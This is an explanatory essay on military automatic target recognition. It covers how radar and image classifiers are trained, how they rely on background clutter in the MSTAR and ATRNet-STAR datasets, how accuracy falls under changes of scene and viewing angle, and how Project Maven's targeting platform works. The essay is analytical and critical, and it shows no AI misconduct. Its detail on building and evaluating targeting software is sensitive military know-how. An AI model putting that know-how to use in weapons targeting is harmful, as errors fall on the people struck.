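# Teaching machines to recognise a legitimate target from labelled images, and why it fails

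## How a target recognition system is built and what it is asked to decide

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and names military objects in sensor data, such as a tank in a radar image, a ship in a satellite photograph or a lorry in drone video. Researchers have worked on it for about fifty years. Most current systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values that engineers tune using images people have labelled. Armed forces want this software because their sensors collect far more than their analysts can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think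 tank.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) systems do very well on the standard published tests but often do worse elsewhere, for reasons that researchers now understand fairly well. Those reasons have become more pressing since armies began using ATR output in deciding what to strike. Such decisions require judging whether an object may lawfully be attacked, rather than just identifying it, and it is far from obvious that a machine could learn to do that from labelled images.

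### From the sensor to the decision

An optical camera records reflected light, so its pictures show shape and colour, but it needs daylight and clear air. An infrared camera records heat, so a running engine stands out at night and a cold one is hard to tell from the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud, and its images show how strongly each patch of ground reflects microwaves back to the radar. A tank in a SAR image appears as a cluster of bright points next to a dark shadow that the beam did not reach, under a grain called speckle. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, point out that even a fairly small change in the viewing angle can change which points are bright.

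The classic processing chain for SAR dates from 1993, when Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed a system in three stages. The first, pre-screening, scans the whole scene and discards ground that is plainly empty. It often uses a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, which flags any pixel that exceeds the average brightness of its surroundings by a set factor. Engineers choose the factor so that empty ground sets off the detector at a fixed, low rate. A scene ten kilometres square, at one pixel for every 0.3 metres, has about 1.1 billion pixels, so even one false alarm per million pixels produces about 1,100 false alarms. The second stage, discrimination, therefore examines each flagged region more closely and rejects rocks, trees and other clutter (everything in a radar image that is neither the object nor its shadow). The third stage, classification, names the object.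 Zhou and colleagues, like many recent writers, refer to pre-screening and discrimination together as detection.

The classifier receives a chip, a small image cut out of the scene around one object. The standard collection of SAR chips is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the United States gathered in the mid-1990s. It holds 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle. An MSTAR chip measures between 128 and 193 pixels across and shows some tens of metres of ground, and a tank fills only a small part of it. The classifier also receives the background in the rest of the chip, so it can learn to recognise that instead of the vehicle.

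For each chip the classifier computes a score for every class on its list, say 0.90 for lorry, 0.07 for bus and 0.03 for tractor. The system reports a lorry only if the lorry score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. Suppose a scene holds 50 lorries and 5,000 other objects that got through detection. With a strict threshold the system might report 40 of the lorries and 25 of the other objects. With a looser one it might report 48 lorries and 250 other objects. The looser threshold raises the probability of detection from 80 to 96 per cent, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent and cuts the share of reports that really are lorries from about 62 per cent to 16. Mathematics alone can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a lorry and how bad it is to raise a false alarm. Whoever sets the threshold makes those military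 and moral judgements, knowingly or not.

Then a person or a weapon acts on the report. If an analyst checks it and notices a false alarm, the error takes a minute of their time, but a munition that steers by its own classifier flies to the object it has misidentified.

### Learning from labelled images

Nobody writes down a rule for what a lorry looks like. ATR still rests largely on supervised learning, as Zhou and colleagues note, and supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label, the answer that a person has attached to it. The network computes a function f(x; θ), with θ standing for all its adjustable values. A loss ℓ measures how badly the output misses the label. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the score that the network gave to the correct class: about 0.1 if that score was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training changes θ in small steps so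 as to bring down the average loss over the n pairs of the training set:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The formula contains no definition of a lorry. The labels are the network's only link to lorries, so it can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average error, even one unrelated to lorries.

A network with enough adjustable values could drive this average close to zero by memorising its examples. To guard against this, researchers hold some of the pairs out of training and test the network on them afterwards. If it names 990 of 1,000 held-out chips correctly, the resulting 99 per cent is statistically sound, with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way. But that margin accounts only for chance in which chips from the collection were chosen for the test. The held-out chips come from the same collection as the training chips, which often means the same sensor, the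 same few sites and even the same individual vehicles.

A test score is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each condition appears in the collection. In an invented example, 95 per cent of the images show dry summer days, and the classifier is right on 99 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent show snow, and it is right on 40 per cent of those. Its test score is 96 per cent, which looks excellent. In a country where 95 per cent of the images show snow and the rest show dry summer days, the same classifier's accuracy would fall to 43 per cent. If the original collection had contained no snow, the test would have given no information about accuracy in snow, however many images it included.

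Radar researchers speak of standard operating conditions when the test images closely resemble the training images, and of extended operating conditions when something differs, such as the angle at which the radar looks down, the configuration of the vehicle or the sensor setting. Zhou and colleagues report that scores on MSTAR are now close to the maximum under standard conditions, but that models trained under those conditions often do worse under extended ones. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) had already compared the leading methods under both and pointed out weaknesses in MSTAR itself. Soldiers have met the problem outside the laboratory. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed targeting software, recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting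 worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they went back to the developers to have it improved.

### What a thing is, and whether anyone may attack it

A drone films a lorry driving along a road. Identifying it as a lorry means assigning it an object class. That depends on how the vehicle is built, so the answer will be the same tomorrow, and almost everyone with a clear view will agree on it. Deciding whether soldiers may lawfully attack it now means judging its legal status, which depends, roughly, on what the lorry contributes to the fighting and what they would gain by destroying it at that moment. If it carries shells to a gun battery on Monday and flour to a bakery on Tuesday, under the same tarpaulin, its legal status may change even though it looks the same.

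A classifier that works from the image alone must give the same output for the same image x. If Monday's and Tuesday's pictures are identical in every pixel but the correct answers differ, the classifier is wrong on one of the two days, and training it on a million more pictures of lorries would not help. This fault differs from reading the background, where the picture contains the answer but the network uses something else. It also differs from cases where informed people know all the facts and still disagree about the correct label y. Lawyers disagree, for example, over a tanker lorry whose only military contribution is that the sale of its oil funds an armed group, so anyone who labels a picture of that lorry must first take a side.

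The word "target" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In radar imagery it means any object of interest in the scene, as *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) defines it. Zhou and colleagues use it in that sense when they illustrate target classification with telling apart two civilian airliners, a Boeing 737 and an Airbus A330, and they list fishery supervision among its uses. In an operations room, however, a target is something that a commander may decide to strike. An engineer can therefore pass on a "target" in the radar sense, and an officer can receive it as one in the military sense, without anyone having asked about its legal status.

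### Project Maven

The best-documented practical example is Project Maven, which the US deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, set up on 26 April 2017. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the deliberately modest first job of helping analysts get through drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, using algorithms to detect and classify objects and raise alerts. Allen (2017) writes that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem in which no lives were at stake, and counting cars in drone footage seemed to fit.

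By December 2017, Allen reports, people had labelled more than 150,000 images one by one, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. The labels named kinds of objects, and Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, said the immediate focus was on 38 classes, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He added that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon." The first algorithm went to the Middle East that December to work on video from ScanEagle drones. A week into its trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, says in *Maven's dawn* that its use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia also began that December.

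Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines many sources of intelligence, including the output of Maven's ATR. Sources use the names differently. CSIS treats Maven as a current programme that includes both the recognition software and the platform, while DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls Project Maven "now-defunct".

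*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference. Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war on Iran. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October, and NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical capability in June. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. In August, a Pentagon official said only that the department was still evaluating its options.

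The vision software marks each object it detects with a yellow box on the user's screen. According to CSIS, the user can then select the detection, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result, all in the same program. If the classifier's output was "lorry, 0.90" when the box appeared, it is still the same when the user orders the attack. Whatever establishes that the lorry is a lawful target has to come from another source.

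On paper, people decide whether a target is lawful. Probasco lists the steps that the 18th Airborne Corps practised with the system: finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, "filtering down to the lawful valid targets", then ranking them, assigning them to units and firing. The legal filter is a separate step after identification, and the chain of command has to approve a strike. How effective that filter is depends on what the people operating it know besides the contents of the yellow box, and on how long they have. About 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people divided those decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

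CSIS holds that the platform speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", since analysts still review the software's labels. That may be true, but the evidence CSIS offers is about speed and staffing, and checking a label confirms only what kind of object has been detected. In Barisha, Syria, in 2019, a US ground commander called in an attack on a vehicle that Maven had detected and human observers had missed. The detection was correct, but the survivor says that the three men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home. Two years earlier, Allen had written that little is at stake when software counts the cars in a drone video, but that the same footage can be used to judge whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so whether soldiers may attack that person.

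## Networks that recognise the background instead of the vehicle

A chip shows a vehicle and the ground around it, and the label doesn't specify which of the two the network should recognise. Teachers of machine learning like to illustrate this problem with a story. In the best-known version, US Army researchers take 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of the pictures, and it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on photographs of its own, and it does no better than chance. The network has learned to distinguish cloudy weather from sunny weather, because the photographers shot the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

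The tank incident probably never happened. No version of the story can be traced to an original report. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern collected published versions going back to 1992 and found that they contradict one another on almost everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. In the version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, the photos differed because someone had developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather.

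The most likely origin of the story is a question from an audience member. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in photographs. He suggested to the speaker that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone checked. Gwern suspects that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were then trying to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their method reduced each picture to its edges and discarded its overall brightness, so it may not have been able to make the mistake Fredkin suggested. Kanal remembered the project as a success, which the Army promptly classified. Because the results were secret, nobody could correct the story as it spread.

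Gwern accepts that dataset bias exists, but thinks the legend exaggerates it. Dataset bias is a quirk in how somebody gathered the data that lets a network score well without learning what it was meant to learn. Engineers now routinely rescale the brightness of their images, and they shift, flip and recolour them during training, which prevents the crudest shortcuts. They usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million or more varied photographs. They can also draw heat maps of the pixels that influence an answer, and a map that highlighted the sky instead of the tank would reveal the problem. If dataset bias were both common and serious, Gwern argues, people could cite plenty of real failures instead of repeating a fictional one.

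Gwern lists some real cases. In one, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wanted to classify 54 kinds of insect. The specimens were kept in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by kind, and students he had hired photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well until a heat map showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects, to classify the images.

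The bubbles were a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to what the label means. A decision rule based on such features is a shortcut if it scores well on tests that resemble the training data. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network learns such a rule because it uses the easiest cue available. Dietterich's classifier had a shortcut because the students had worked through the specimens in batches. People who collect radar images of vehicles also work in batches.

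### Ten vehicles on a field of grass

MSTAR, the radar collection from the 1990s, is the best-studied case. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of SAR recognition still rely on it. MSTAR's ten vehicle types are two tanks, four other armoured vehicles, an artillery vehicle, an anti-aircraft vehicle, a military lorry and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then has to name the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees.

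The vehicle always sits in the middle of the chip, surrounded by grass. The collectors worked on three grasslands, but Liu and colleagues report that most of the public images come from a single location. Grass that looks uniform to a person can reflect radar unevenly, because its height, density and moisture all affect how strongly it reflects, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. If each vehicle stood on its own patch while the aircraft recorded it from every side, the patch's appearance would correlate with the label in both the training and test images.

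That explanation is an inference. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, notes that the details of the collection that might account for the pattern are not public, but the pattern itself is easy to measure. Li and colleagues computed the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. The ratio varies between vehicle types, but for each type it is about the same in the training and test sets. A network can therefore learn to use the brightness of the ground to help identify the vehicle.

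Radar researchers have known this for a long time. Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. By Shaya's account, they also warned against expecting such scores in real conditions. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, pointed out that some methods did well on MSTAR even when the targets were hidden. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, observed that the highest-scoring neural networks of the time did not account for the link between training clutter and test clutter. They trained a network on clutter alone, and Shaya reports that it correctly identified more than 40 per cent of the vehicles without having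 been shown any of them, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Heat maps led to the same conclusion. Shaya also reports that in 2018 Heiligers and Huizing drew them for a network that was right 97.6 per cent of the time, and found that it relied on the clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. By 2020 Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf had listed the correlated background among the collection's major flaws. They added that cropping the chips, a common remedy, had caused confusion because researchers cropped to different sizes and left in different amounts of grass.

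### Hiding parts of the picture

A heat map shows where a network is sensitive, but not how many of its answers depend on each region. To measure this, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, took a network that correctly identified 98 per cent of the MSTAR test chips and, without retraining it, blacked out parts of those chips. Accuracy fell to 27 per cent when the vehicle was hidden. It fell almost as far, to 33 per cent, when the background clutter was hidden and the vehicle and its shadow were left visible.

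The averages hide large differences between vehicles. The network recognised the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, 99 per cent of the time from the vehicle alone and 4 per cent of the time without it, as a vehicle recogniser should. It recognised the BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, 6 per cent of the time from the vehicle alone and 70 per cent of the time from the clutter alone. On the full chips, its accuracy was 99 per cent for the ZSU and 100 per cent for the BTR70, so those results alone would not have shown the difference.

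The network labelled 97 per cent of ZIL lorry images correctly from clutter alone, but Belloni, Aouf and colleagues suggest that it may answer "ZIL" when it is unsure, in which case almost any damaged picture of a ZIL would count as a success. Nothing like the black patches appeared in the training images, so part of the fall to 33 per cent may come from the black surround and not from the missing grass. Geng and colleagues avoided that problem by swapping in different clutter at test time. Shaya reports that accuracy then fell to between 50 and 60 per cent, even though the vehicles had not changed. This was a milder result than Belloni's.

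Li and colleagues wanted a single number for how much each region contributes. They borrowed one from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the target (T), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C), and v stands for how well the network does when it is shown only certain regions. Adding the clutter may help a lot or a little, depending on what is already visible, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which the three regions could be revealed:

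φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(T,C) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(T,S,C) − v(T,S)]

Belloni's accuracies are 34 per cent for the target alone, 16 for the shadow alone, 23 for the clutter alone, 33 for target and shadow, 65 for target and clutter, 27 for shadow and clutter, and 98 for all three. The network always gives an entirely black chip the same answer, which is right about one time in ten, so v(∅) is roughly 10. The clutter's value is then 4.3 + 5.2 + 1.8 + 21.7, or 33 points. The same calculation gives the target 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5. The three values add up to the 88 points between 10 and 98 per cent, and the clutter accounts for 37.5 per cent of that total.

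Li and colleagues applied the method to eight networks, using their internal scores instead of their accuracy. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to almost 50 per cent. ConvNeXtTiny had the largest share and also the best test score, 98.2 per cent, so a researcher choosing by test score would have picked the network that relied most on clutter.

Li and colleagues also tested whether differences in signal-to-clutter ratio between vehicle types explained the networks' reliance on clutter. They randomly rescaled the brightness of the clutter to give every vehicle type a similar ratio. The clutter's share fell but remained considerable in the larger networks. Rescaling does not change the texture of the ground, and they conclude that a network with enough adjustable values can memorise that texture as well.

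### What the background contains and what the network uses

Belloni's network scored 23 per cent on MSTAR images of clutter alone. Shaya also used MSTAR, but blacked out the vehicle and got 73.3 per cent. The experiments used different networks and differed in other ways, but the main difference is what they tested.

Belloni and colleagues trained their network on whole chips and hid parts of the image only in the test, which measures what one finished network depends on. Shaya blacked out the vehicle in the training images as well, so the network could learn to use the background, and this measures how much information the background contains. A network trained on whole chips might leave much of that information unused, so it may do badly when tested on the background alone even if the background is informative. For the same reason, a good score after training on backgrounds doesn't prove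 that a network trained on whole chips relies on them.

Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and averaged every figure over three training runs. In one condition a black square covered the vehicle, and in another everything outside a square around the vehicle was black. The square was the same size in every chip, so the network could not use it to infer the vehicle's size.

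The 73.3 per cent figure for MSTAR comes from covering the middle of each chip with a square 96 pixels wide, which leaves only a 16-pixel frame of ground visible. A smaller square, which leaves more ground visible, gave almost the same result, 74.9 per cent, so the information is spread across the grass rather than concentrated around the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch still reached 61.8 per cent on the 16-pixel frame, so the effect doesn't depend on a large, pretrained model.

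Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to improve on MSTAR, which they criticised for the "pseudo-correlation between target and background". They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy lorries, in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They also shifted the vehicles away from the centre of the chips. ATRNet-STAR is the largest public collection of its kind, with 194,324 images by their count, although Shaya points out that this includes every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

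Shaya ran the same tests on it, first with training and test images from the same five settings and then with the official change of scene. In that second setup, the network trains on images of sandstone and bare soil and is tested on images of the city, the factory and the woodland.

| Test | Whole chip | Vehicle blacked out | Only the square around the vehicle | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
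| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network that never saw the vehicles, which were hidden by black squares, still identified nearly two-thirds of them correctly from 40 types. Varied scenery had not stopped the network from using the background as a shortcut. Because the vehicles are off-centre, the position of the square might also have revealed the type. Shaya tested this with a network that received only the square's position, and it scored 5.2 per cent.

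The way the collection divides its images may explain the rest. The standard split assigns them at random, 70 per cent to training and 30 per cent to testing. Liu and colleagues write that time and cost kept them from moving the vehicles often. Two pictures of the same van in the same spot, taken from neighbouring angles, can therefore be split between training and testing, and a network that recognises the spot will identify the van correctly. Using five settings does little to prevent this if each vehicle occupies only a few spots within them.

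Background that helps a network in its training scenes can hinder it in new ones. The network trained on whole chips was right 96.8 per cent of the time on fresh images from its training scenes, but only 22.8 per cent of the time elsewhere. The network that saw only the square around the vehicle scored 94.7 per cent in the familiar scenes and 30.8 per cent in the new ones. Hiding the surroundings improved accuracy in the city, the factory and the woodland. Because these networks had the vehicle in view, the comparison shows that they were still using the background and that it misled them. Shaya's figure of 63.3 per cent could not have established that by itself.

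But eight points is a small part of the 74 lost when the scene changed. Even with its surroundings hidden, the vehicle was hard to recognise in the new scenes. One reason is that buildings and trees in the city, factory and woodland scenes cast radar shadows across the vehicles, and their echoes overlap with the vehicles' own. The experiment changes the ground, shadows and echoes together, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

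The squares are also much larger than the vehicles. In ATRNet-STAR, the typical vehicle fits a box 45 pixels wide, but the square around it is 80 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the supposedly vehicle-only picture shows something else. The eight points may therefore understate the harm that the background does. For the same reason, the 98.5 per cent that Shaya reports for MSTAR vehicles does not quite prove that the vehicle alone is enough. Heiligers and Huizing provide better evidence, because they cut along the vehicle's outline and their network still scored 97.2 per cent. A network can therefore learn to tell the MSTAR vehicles apart without the background.

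### A network raised on radar

A network first trained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle than ConvNeXt-Small, which was first trained on everyday photographs. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that researchers can adapt to their own tasks. Its developers trained it to fill in missing parts of about 180,000 SAR images. Shaya adapted it to both collections and repeated the tests.

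On whole chips it did as well as ConvNeXt-Small, scoring 99.1 per cent on MSTAR and 91.3 per cent on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle blacked out it scored 79.2 and 67.5 per cent respectively, a lead over ConvNeXt-Small of four to six points that appeared in every run. In new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent on whole chips and 26.1 per cent on the square around the vehicle.

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X "leans on the background more". The blackout figures support the slightly weaker claim that it can extract more from the background when it has no other information. The comparison in new scenes tests whether it also uses the background more when the vehicle is in view. Hiding the surroundings there raised SARATR-X's score by about nine points and ConvNeXt-Small's by eight, which is too close to tell them apart. Training on radar clearly did not solve the problem. Shaya suggests that training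 a network to fill in missing patches of terrain may make it good at recognising terrain, but this has not yet been tested. These results cover only one foundation model with one training recipe, and Liu and colleagues' benchmark reverses the ranking of the two networks in new scenes, with 19.5 per cent for SARATR-X and 16.5 for a ConvNeXt.

### Why training prefers the background

An invented example shows how a sensible learning procedure arrives at a bad rule. A classifier has to tell tanks from lorries, which are equally common in the collection, using two cues, the vehicle's shape and the background. Shape indicates the right answer in 85 per cent of the images. The background does so in 95 per cent, because the collectors parked nearly all the tanks on gravel and nearly all the lorries on grass. The errors of the two cues are independent.

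The best way to combine independent cues is to give each a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right:

shape: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

The classifier adds a cue's weight if the cue points to a tank, subtracts it if the cue points to a lorry, and answers "tank" if the total is above zero. When the cues conflict, the answer always follows the background, because its weight is 2.94 and shape's is 1.73. Shape therefore never changes the answer, although an inspector who saw its substantial weight might be reassured.

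On the training data, the classifier is right to follow the background when it conflicts with the vehicle's shape. The two cues conflict in 18.5 per cent of the images, and the background indicates the correct label in 77 per cent of those. The classifier scores 95 per cent in training and about 95 per cent on held-out images from the same collection. A classifier that used only shape would score 85 per cent, so a buyer comparing these scores would reject it.

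Then the army takes the classifier to a region where tanks mostly stand on grass and lorries on gravel, so the background agrees with the label only 20 per cent of the time. Its accuracy drops to 20 per cent, far worse than a coin toss. The rival would still be right 85 per cent of the time.

A more varied collection of images would have prevented this. If the collectors had moved the vehicles around until the background agreed with the label only 60 per cent of the time, the background's weight would have been 0.41, and shape would have decided the classification whenever the two disagreed. Collecting ten times as many images of the same kind would only have made the estimates of the two weights, 1.73 and 2.94, more precise.

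Real networks can draw on thousands of overlapping cues, and in MSTAR the vehicle is a better cue than the grass. But training gives some weight to any cue that lowers the average loss, and in a new place the weight on the grass can cause errors when two classes score almost equally. The order in which a network learns cues also matters. When Li and colleagues followed a network called A-ConvNet through its training, the clutter's share of the credit for its classifications rose at the beginning, before the network made much use of the vehicles.

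### How much of Gwern's scepticism survives

Gwern is right about the legend, and the radar evidence supports some of the argument about modern networks. The precautions help. Li and colleagues found that pretraining ConvNeXtTiny on ordinary photographs reduced its use of clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55 to 98 per cent. When Belloni, Aouf and colleagues randomly shifted the images during training, their network concentrated more on distinctive parts of the vehicles, such as the turrets. All of these networks had learned something about vehicles, so none failed as completely as the one in the story.

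The precautions did not stop networks from relying on the background. Shaya's network was first trained on photographs, and Shaya rescaled the contrast of each chip and flipped and shifted the images during training, but the network could still identify the vehicle's type from a strip of grass. ConvNeXtTiny was also first trained on photographs, and half its score came from clutter. Gwern's strongest argument is that a simple shortcut can hardly work across millions of pictures taken by thousands of photographers. Military radar has no such collection, and Liu and colleagues needed nearly two years, a drone and 14 people for the labelling to cover five scenes.

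Heat maps and blackout tests expose the problem, as Gwern predicted, but only when somebody uses them. Schumacher and Rosenbach published their warning in 2004, yet *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) still says that current models tend to focus on clutter and get much worse on unfamiliar backgrounds. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) still calls learning from the background a common pitfall of MSTAR. Shaya reckons that the missing check takes two extra training runs. Researchers have had little reason to do them, because networks can score well on the benchmark by recognising the background.

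Gwern also expects dataset bias to limit itself, because the errors a system makes in use become new training examples. That works for a company that sorts photographs, whose customers complain about mistakes. After an air strike, somebody has to reach the wreck, identify it and tell the people who label the images. If nobody does, a mistaken strike may be recorded as a destroyed tank.

The evidence that the shortcut does much harm in practice is thinner than the legend or the 73.3 per cent suggests. All these experiments used research collections, and none documents a fielded system that picked out the wrong vehicle because of the background. In the one experiment that measures how much performance drops in new surroundings, most of the drop remained after the background was removed. The shortcut is real and makes the published scores a poor guide, but a recogniser without it would still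 fail on most vehicles in an unfamiliar city.

Gwern worries more about a system that pursues the wrong goal well, which better data would not fix. The radar researchers did not have this problem, because everyone agrees on what a T-72 is and can see which pixels belong to it, so they knew where to put the black square. Someone who wanted to run the same check on a classifier of legitimate targets would not know what to cover up. A gun battery beside a lorry is background if the classifier only has to recognise the lorry, but it may be the best evidence in the picture of what the lorry is doing there.

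## What a new place, season or viewing angle does to accuracy

Hiding the surroundings recovered only eight of the 74 points that Shaya's network lost in new scenes, so most of the loss probably has other causes. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

### What can change

A collection of labelled images is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of image x occurring with label y. This distribution is the product of P(x), the probability of the image, and P(y|x), the probability of the label given the image. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, describe shift as a mismatch between the joint distribution in training and the one in use.

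Sometimes the distribution of input images, P(x), changes. An infrared classifier trained on lorries with warm engines may be used on lorries that have stood in the cold all night. The correct label is still "lorry", but the training loss never penalised wrong answers on images like these, so the network's output is more or less arbitrary.

The mix of classes, P(y), can also change. Suppose a certain blurred shape appears in 30 per cent of tank pictures and 10 per cent of lorry pictures. If tanks and lorries are equally common, the shape means a tank 75 per cent of the time:

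(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

In a district with one tank for every 19 lorries, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.015 / 0.11, or about 14 per cent, that the vehicle is a tank. The best answer is now "lorry", although neither vehicle looks any different. An engineer who knows the new proportions can correct for this with arithmetic, without new images.

The hardest case is when the correct label for the same image changes. Suppose a classifier reports enemy tanks, and the army using it captures thirty of them and drives them into battle. The images look the same as before, so an engineer checking them for anything unusual would not discover that "enemy tank" is now wrong for some of them. The label "T-72" would still be correct unless somebody redefined the term, but legal status can change while appearance stays the same, as when a lorry carries shells one day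 and flour the next.

In all the tests described below, the model classifies objects, so the tests measure how new images affect accuracy, although in some of them the mix of classes changes too. It changes in Shaya's change of scene, because two of the five scenes, bare soil and woodland, contain only 11 of the 40 vehicle types. Bare soil is one of the training scenes, so those 11 types had about twice as many training images as the others.

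### Looking down from a different angle

When a radar points down more steeply, much of the change in its image follows from simple geometry. A lorry 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow 9.3 metres long at 15 degrees and 1.4 metres long at 60. The pulse also returns from the lorry's roof before it returns from the ground directly below, so the roof appears too close to the radar. This effect, called layover, displaces the roof on a map of the ground by 0.7 metres at 15 degrees and 4.3 metres at 60. The standard MSTAR test changes the angle by only two degrees.

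ATRNet-STAR has images taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, and Shaya used them to measure how accuracy falls as the gap between training and test angles grows. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of these angles that leave at least one out for testing, three times each. Every network trained on 230 chips per vehicle type, so one trained at two angles got 115 per type from each. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

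The networks trained at a single angle show the effect of viewing angle most clearly. Where the training and test angles match, the accuracy figure is for held-out chips from that angle.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
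| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the gap between the training and test angles, but not only on that. A network trained at 45 degrees did better at 15 degrees than at 60, even though 60 is closer to 45. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting points all change fastest at steep angles, but has not tested this. The geometry supports this for layover, but shadows change most at shallow angles, so they can't be the reason that 60 degrees is so hard.

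More training angles did not help on average. At a 15-degree gap between training and test angles, accuracy was 57.9 per cent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. For a test at 45 degrees, replacing half of the 30-degree images with 15-degree ones cut accuracy from 71.0 to 63.9 per cent, because the 30-degree images were more useful. A second angle did help when images from the nearest angle gave poor results on their own. Training only at 60 degrees gave 49.8 per cent at 45 degrees, and splitting the same number of images between 15 and 60 degrees raised that to 56.9.

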